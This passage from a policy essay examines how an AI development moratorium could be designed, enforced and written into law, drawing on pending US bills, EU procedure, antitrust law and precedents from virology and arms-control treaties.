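Progress would probably run into limits long before the point shown in the last row. But even the threefold rate would let a small company train a model like Astra. A pause could last a decade only if training methods improved much more slowly. They might, because researchers would have few chips for testing ideas. But researchers could still run thousands of agents on inference-only chips to look for better methods, so a ten-year pause would probably need restrictions on research as well.

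Another objection is cost. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, replacing 20.2 million chips would cost about $630 billion. Much of this isn't an extra cost, because AI chips typically last only a few years and their owners would have to replace them anyway. An earlier proposal to stop making AI chips, *we need a hardware moratorium now*, acknowledges that scientists, weather forecasters and hospitals use the same chips. The laboratory in case B, for example, would have to train its protein model in one of the scientific preserves.

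Building models into hardware also makes them hard to correct. If the hospital's chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine, nobody could change the weights etched into its chip. The HC1 has room for adapters, small sets of additional weights that adjust a model's behaviour. An adapter might correct the fault, but another might add abilities that a regulator wanted to keep out. A chip that loads its model from a file, and accepts only files with a regulator's digital signature, would be better for most users. Developers could then correct mistakes, at the risk that somebody eventually gets around the signature check. Etched chips make more sense in places that inspectors can't visit.

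### Deciding case D

The company in case D is building a new model. If it declares the project, inspectors only have to refuse permission. If it instead claims to be serving the old model to customers, inspectors would have to detect the lie, which is harder.

Inspectors could probably detect a hidden training project that used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would take about 24 million chip-hours at the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining, and perhaps twice that in reinforcement learning, which would keep 20,000 chips busy for 100 days. A site of that size is hard to hide. Its electricity use might not reveal the training, because most of the work would be inference. But once training had changed the model, its answers would no longer match those of the old weights. The company would also have to identify customers who had received an enormous number of answers. If it refused to let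 inspectors re-run its work, they should order it to switch the chips off.

Inspectors could learn more by examining the whole company. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to give American and Chinese inspectors physical access to frontier companies and let them read code, work logs and internal messages. Inspectors could then directly check whether companies were obeying limits on post-training, but each country would learn a lot about the other's methods.

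A project as small as the R1 run could escape all of these checks by using an unmonitored cluster. To stop such runs, governments would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and penalties severe enough to deter companies.

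## Writing the boundary into law and revising it

Penalties deter a company only if it can tell what the law prohibits. Lawmakers have to decide who may change a limit, which models and research to exempt, and who must prove that a project is dangerous. Members of the US Congress are now making these choices.

### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

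| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | Every advanced model needs approval | No binding federal standards |
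| Pace of development | The government may limit it | No direct limit | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a moratorium. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

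On paper, CAISI could set the permitted growth at zero. But a court might doubt that Congress meant to allow a complete stop when it wrote about "bounds", especially since the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so if it wants a moratorium, it should authorise one explicitly.

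### A number or a general standard

A fixed number lets a company know in advance whether its project is legal and leaves officials little room to favour anyone. But it goes out of date, a problem that *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls "governance misspecification".

Setting the limit in dollars instead of operations doesn't solve this. The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems whose training compute cost over $100 million at US cloud prices. At the speed and price DeepSeek reported, that buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price of computing halved, $100 million would buy twice as much, and the limit would loosen without a vote. The company in case D might spend roughly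 $97 million on reinforcement learning, so whether the bill covers its system could depend on whether the original pretraining counts toward the cost.

The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that exempts any new model. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill excludes both incidents during structured testing and systems that aren't offered to customers, so it might not cover the event that prompted it.

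General standards last longer but give officials more discretion. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify which humans or which tasks, so an official who disliked a company could argue that its chatbot already qualifies, while the company could argue that no model will ever match people at everything.

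A bill that bans "superintelligence" needs to define the term, because its ordinary meaning is no longer reliable. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. Without its own definition, the bill could also ban existing AI, such as a hospital's chatbot.

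Small differences in wording matter too. The Great American AI Act, a June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws, unlike the draft, require this harm to come from a single incident. If criminals used one model in 30 separate attacks and seriously injured two people in each, the total could meet the draft's definition but not the state ones.

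It is probably best to put the aim and the forbidden kinds of work in the law itself, and the numerical limits in a schedule that an agency can revise. A company could then look up its limit, and a court could judge any change against the stated aim.

### Who may change the limit

The EU has a procedure like this. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the compute threshold for systemic risk by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislature. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the new figure and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the change within three months, or extend that period by another three. They can also revoke the Commission's power to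 change the threshold.

This is fast for legislation, but if the computing needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it falls by 36% in three months and 59% in six. The time the Commission spends preparing its proposal adds to the delay. A government could save time by authorising a schedule of reductions in advance and letting the agency depart from it when the evidence changes.

Congress couldn't copy the European veto exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber can't cancel an executive decision. Congress can overturn an agency's rule only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president, who may veto it. An American agency with power over the limit would therefore be harder to restrain than the Commission.

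The law could let the agency tighten a limit immediately but require it to publish its reasons and defend the decision in court within weeks. Loosening a limit could take longer, since a mistaken delay does less harm than a mistaken permission if the danger is as great as supporters of a moratorium believe. Someone who doubts the danger would want loosening to be faster than tightening. The agency would also need its own evidence, or it would depend on figures from the companies it regulates. The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by Rep. Whitesides's office, would help by directing CAISI to track how much of the work of developing later models AI systems do themselves.

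Legislators can also set a law to expire. The June draft's auditing and transparency rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Expiry is a sensible check on rules that may become outdated, but it is riskier for a moratorium, because if Congress deadlocked, the restriction would end all at once and release any overhang. It would be safer for the limit to rise gradually by default.

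A limit based on today's methods could be far too loose by the time it takes effect. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin.

### Exempting existing models and research

A law that lets people keep using existing AI needs a cut-off date. If a legislature announces in March that it will exempt every model finished by September, companies will spend those six months training as many as they can. The cut-off should therefore be the day the government announces the plan. The law needn't punish a company for training that was legal at the time, but it can refuse to exempt a model finished after the cut-off.

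The exemption should apply to a particular weights file, identified by its digital fingerprint, and not to a product name. Otherwise a company could keep replacing the model behind an exempt name. The exemption should also cover only models that customers were already using, so that a company can't claim an unreleased prototype as an existing product. The EU instead gave models on the market before August 2025 an extra two years to comply, without exempting them permanently.

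The law should include an emergency rule that lets the government withdraw even an exempt model if the model turns out to be able to help someone cause a catastrophe. The rule should require evidence about that specific model and give its users, such as the hospital in case A, time to switch to another whenever the danger allows. The government therefore should not promise permanent access to every existing model.

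Exempting research is riskier because frontier development is itself research. A licence for release, as in the MONITOR Act, does not restrict the agents in case E, because their model is already on sale and its successor doesn't exist yet. The SAFE AI Act could restrict these agents through its limits on inputs, and its evaluators would test new models before a company used them internally.

California may act sooner. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the governor has recommended giving the state the power to cap the computing a company devotes to having AIs do AI research. The recommendation had not become law by early December, when the legislature was about to return. The cap's effect would depend on which computing it counts. If it counted only the agents' own inference, it would hardly restrict the company in case E, because nearly all the computing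 goes into the experiments the agents design.

A law could list the kinds of research it permits, such as tests of finished models, studies of how existing models work and training runs below a fixed size, and let laboratories apply for permission to do anything else. Such a list would omit some useful safety work, but a general exemption for "AI safety research" would cover whatever a company chose to describe that way.

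### Who has to prove what

The MONITOR Act would make a developer wait for approval, while Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would put much more of the burden on the government. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control could foreseeably cause harm in the near future, and that the harm would exceed the June draft's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

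Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. Judicial approval protects companies from officials who want to punish them for other reasons. But the evidence requirement is better suited to stopping a dangerous product that is about to reach the market than to enforcing a moratorium. The company in case D might be months from a finished model, and nobody could show a near-term risk of 50 deaths from a training run that has barely begun. The original FRONTIER Act's test for suspending development, an "imminent catastrophic risk", has the same weakness.

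Deadlines can also shift the burden onto the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a powerful model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar provision in another framework because such a review restricts companies only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to finish it on time.

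Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October. Five companies working at that pace would produce about 45 a year, or nearly one a week. If half of them needed review, an agency with a small staff could miss its deadlines and approve some by default. Under a moratorium, a missed deadline should mean that the project stays stopped, at least for large general-purpose models. Approval by default would be fairer to the start-up in case C, which can't wait months for permission to fine-tune a contract model.

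Putting the burden on developers won't help much if they can meet it with paperwork. Zvi Mowshowitz supports independently audited risk reports but doesn't know how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. He says Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping another for its own use. An agency should therefore be able to run its own tests and read the underlying records. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups made a broader demand in a September letter to the Senate, asking for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits.

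Disputes will still arise, and the outcome may depend on whether work continues until they are settled. If a company can keep training until a judge rules, it may finish the model before losing the case. But an official who can stop the work indefinitely has little reason to hurry. A reasonable compromise is an immediate stop that lapses after, say, 30 days unless a court confirms it. Judges would need technical advisers who could see trade secrets, and the agency should publish as much of each decision as it can so that other companies know what is allowed.

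### When companies agree on limits themselves

Companies could agree to slow down together without waiting for legislation, but that might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as an output restriction, like factories agreeing to make fewer cars.

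Courts judge many agreements by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But if a court decides that an agreement's only purpose is to restrict output, it condemns the agreement without that weighing, and a good safety argument probably won't change the result. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was bad. An AI company that told a court competition makes AI dangerous would have much the same problem.

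Prosecutors can bring criminal charges against executives over an illegal agreement, and private parties who prove that the agreement injured them can recover three times their losses. An existing law on joint research gives companies partial protection, but Holland & Knight doubts that it is enough for pacing.

A company can still slow down by itself, as Anthropic did with its 14-day waiting period, and competitors can jointly ask Congress for a law. They can also share the cost of safety research while each sets its own timetable. None of these steps assures a company that its rivals will wait too. Congress could provide that assurance by imposing the limit directly or by letting companies agree on one under government supervision.

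A legal exemption could let the leading companies choose a limit that suited them and kept newcomers out. Congress should confine any exemption to a published safety limit, have a public agency approve it, and continue to forbid agreements on prices or customers. It should also end the exemption after a fixed time, since companies that benefit from an agreement can always find reasons to extend it.

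The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't solve the problem. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, create an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee everything.

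The companies later agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, and to set minimum internal standards and hold a board committee meeting by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it has no penalties and no rule about who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

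None of those four layers limits training or research, so a company could fulfil every commitment while developing AI as fast as it liked. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If those meetings turned to slowing development, the president's signature would be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that federal officials' tacit approval did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices.

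### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government paused funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading, in mammals through the air. The pause exempted tests of naturally occurring viruses unless researchers expected the tests to have either effect.

The definition covered more research than its drafters had in mind. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test treatments were adapting the virus to infect them. This work fell under the pause because mice are mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

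The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced the list of three viruses, which had been too broad in places, with a general standard. Officials would now review any project that they "reasonably anticipated" would create an enhanced version of a pathogen likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people. The definition excluded vaccine development and surveillance. By early 2023, only three projects had gone through the department's full review, and the Government Accountability Office criticised the policy for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant. The new definition may have been too easy for a funding office to read narrowly.

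The day before a broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, Trump ordered a new pause on "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. His definition covered any infectious agent or toxin and listed seven worrying outcomes. The NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. After more than a decade, officials and scientists were still arguing about which experiments counted as dangerous gain-of-function research.

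A moratorium on AI could face similar arguments over safety research, so governments should set up its exemption process before it begins. But the comparison with virology is weak in two ways. The government could stop most of the virology experiments by withholding grants, whereas AI companies fund their own work. Virologists can also usually name the virus and the change they intend to make, while an AI company may not know what a training run will produce.

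### Peaceful uses of nuclear energy

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is much like a moratorium that allows continued use of existing AI. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

The treaty doesn't define a nuclear weapon, but it bars these countries from acquiring any nuclear explosive, including devices meant for digging canals or mines. The drafters understood that a device built for peaceful use would work equally well as a bomb. India, which never joined, showed why this mattered in 1974 when it called its first nuclear test a peaceful explosion. It had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use.

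The treaty is less clear about enrichment, which increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Starting from natural uranium, a country that has reached 5% has already done about seven tenths of the work needed to reach 90%, and a country that has reached 20% has done about nine tenths. Iran has long claimed that Article IV gives it a right to enrich, while the United States denies that this right exists.

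Permitted AI models could leave a country close to having prohibited ones. Training R1 from its base model added only about 5% to the computation used to train the base model, so a country allowed to keep powerful base models would need little further training to break the rules. Negotiators should specify which intermediate products, such as base models, are legal rather than rely on a general right to peaceful AI.

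Uranium is much easier to count than AI capability, though. Inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. Critics argued in the 1990s that skilled designers need less, but the amount doesn't fall several-fold every year. A country also can't copy uranium the way it can copy a file of model weights. And a power station doesn't help engineers invent a better bomb the way a commercial model can help researchers build its successor.

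### Judging biology by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It has no list of forbidden germs, so a hospital may keep a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, though a government may not grow tonnes of it for an attack.

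This definition has worked well as biology has advanced. It covers organisms that nobody could have made in the 1970s, and member states have repeatedly confirmed that it applies to new techniques. Enforcement has been much less successful. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built a very large weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

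The convention has no inspectors who could have settled the matter earlier. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American secrets. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so an inspector needs to learn what people intend to do with it as well as what they have.

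A purpose test would help an AI law distinguish between the two start-ups that fine-tune the same model, one for legal contracts and the other for AI research. It would also be hard for a company to evade by inventing a new training method. But applying the test would require access to instructions, data and staff, which the convention's members never agreed to give each other.

Purpose is also the wrong test for frontier models. A government that stockpiles anthrax for war intends harm, but a company that trains a dangerous model may sincerely want to cure diseases with it. The companies in cases D and E could honestly claim a peaceful purpose and continue their work. The law would have to forbid attempts to build a more capable general model, whatever their purpose.
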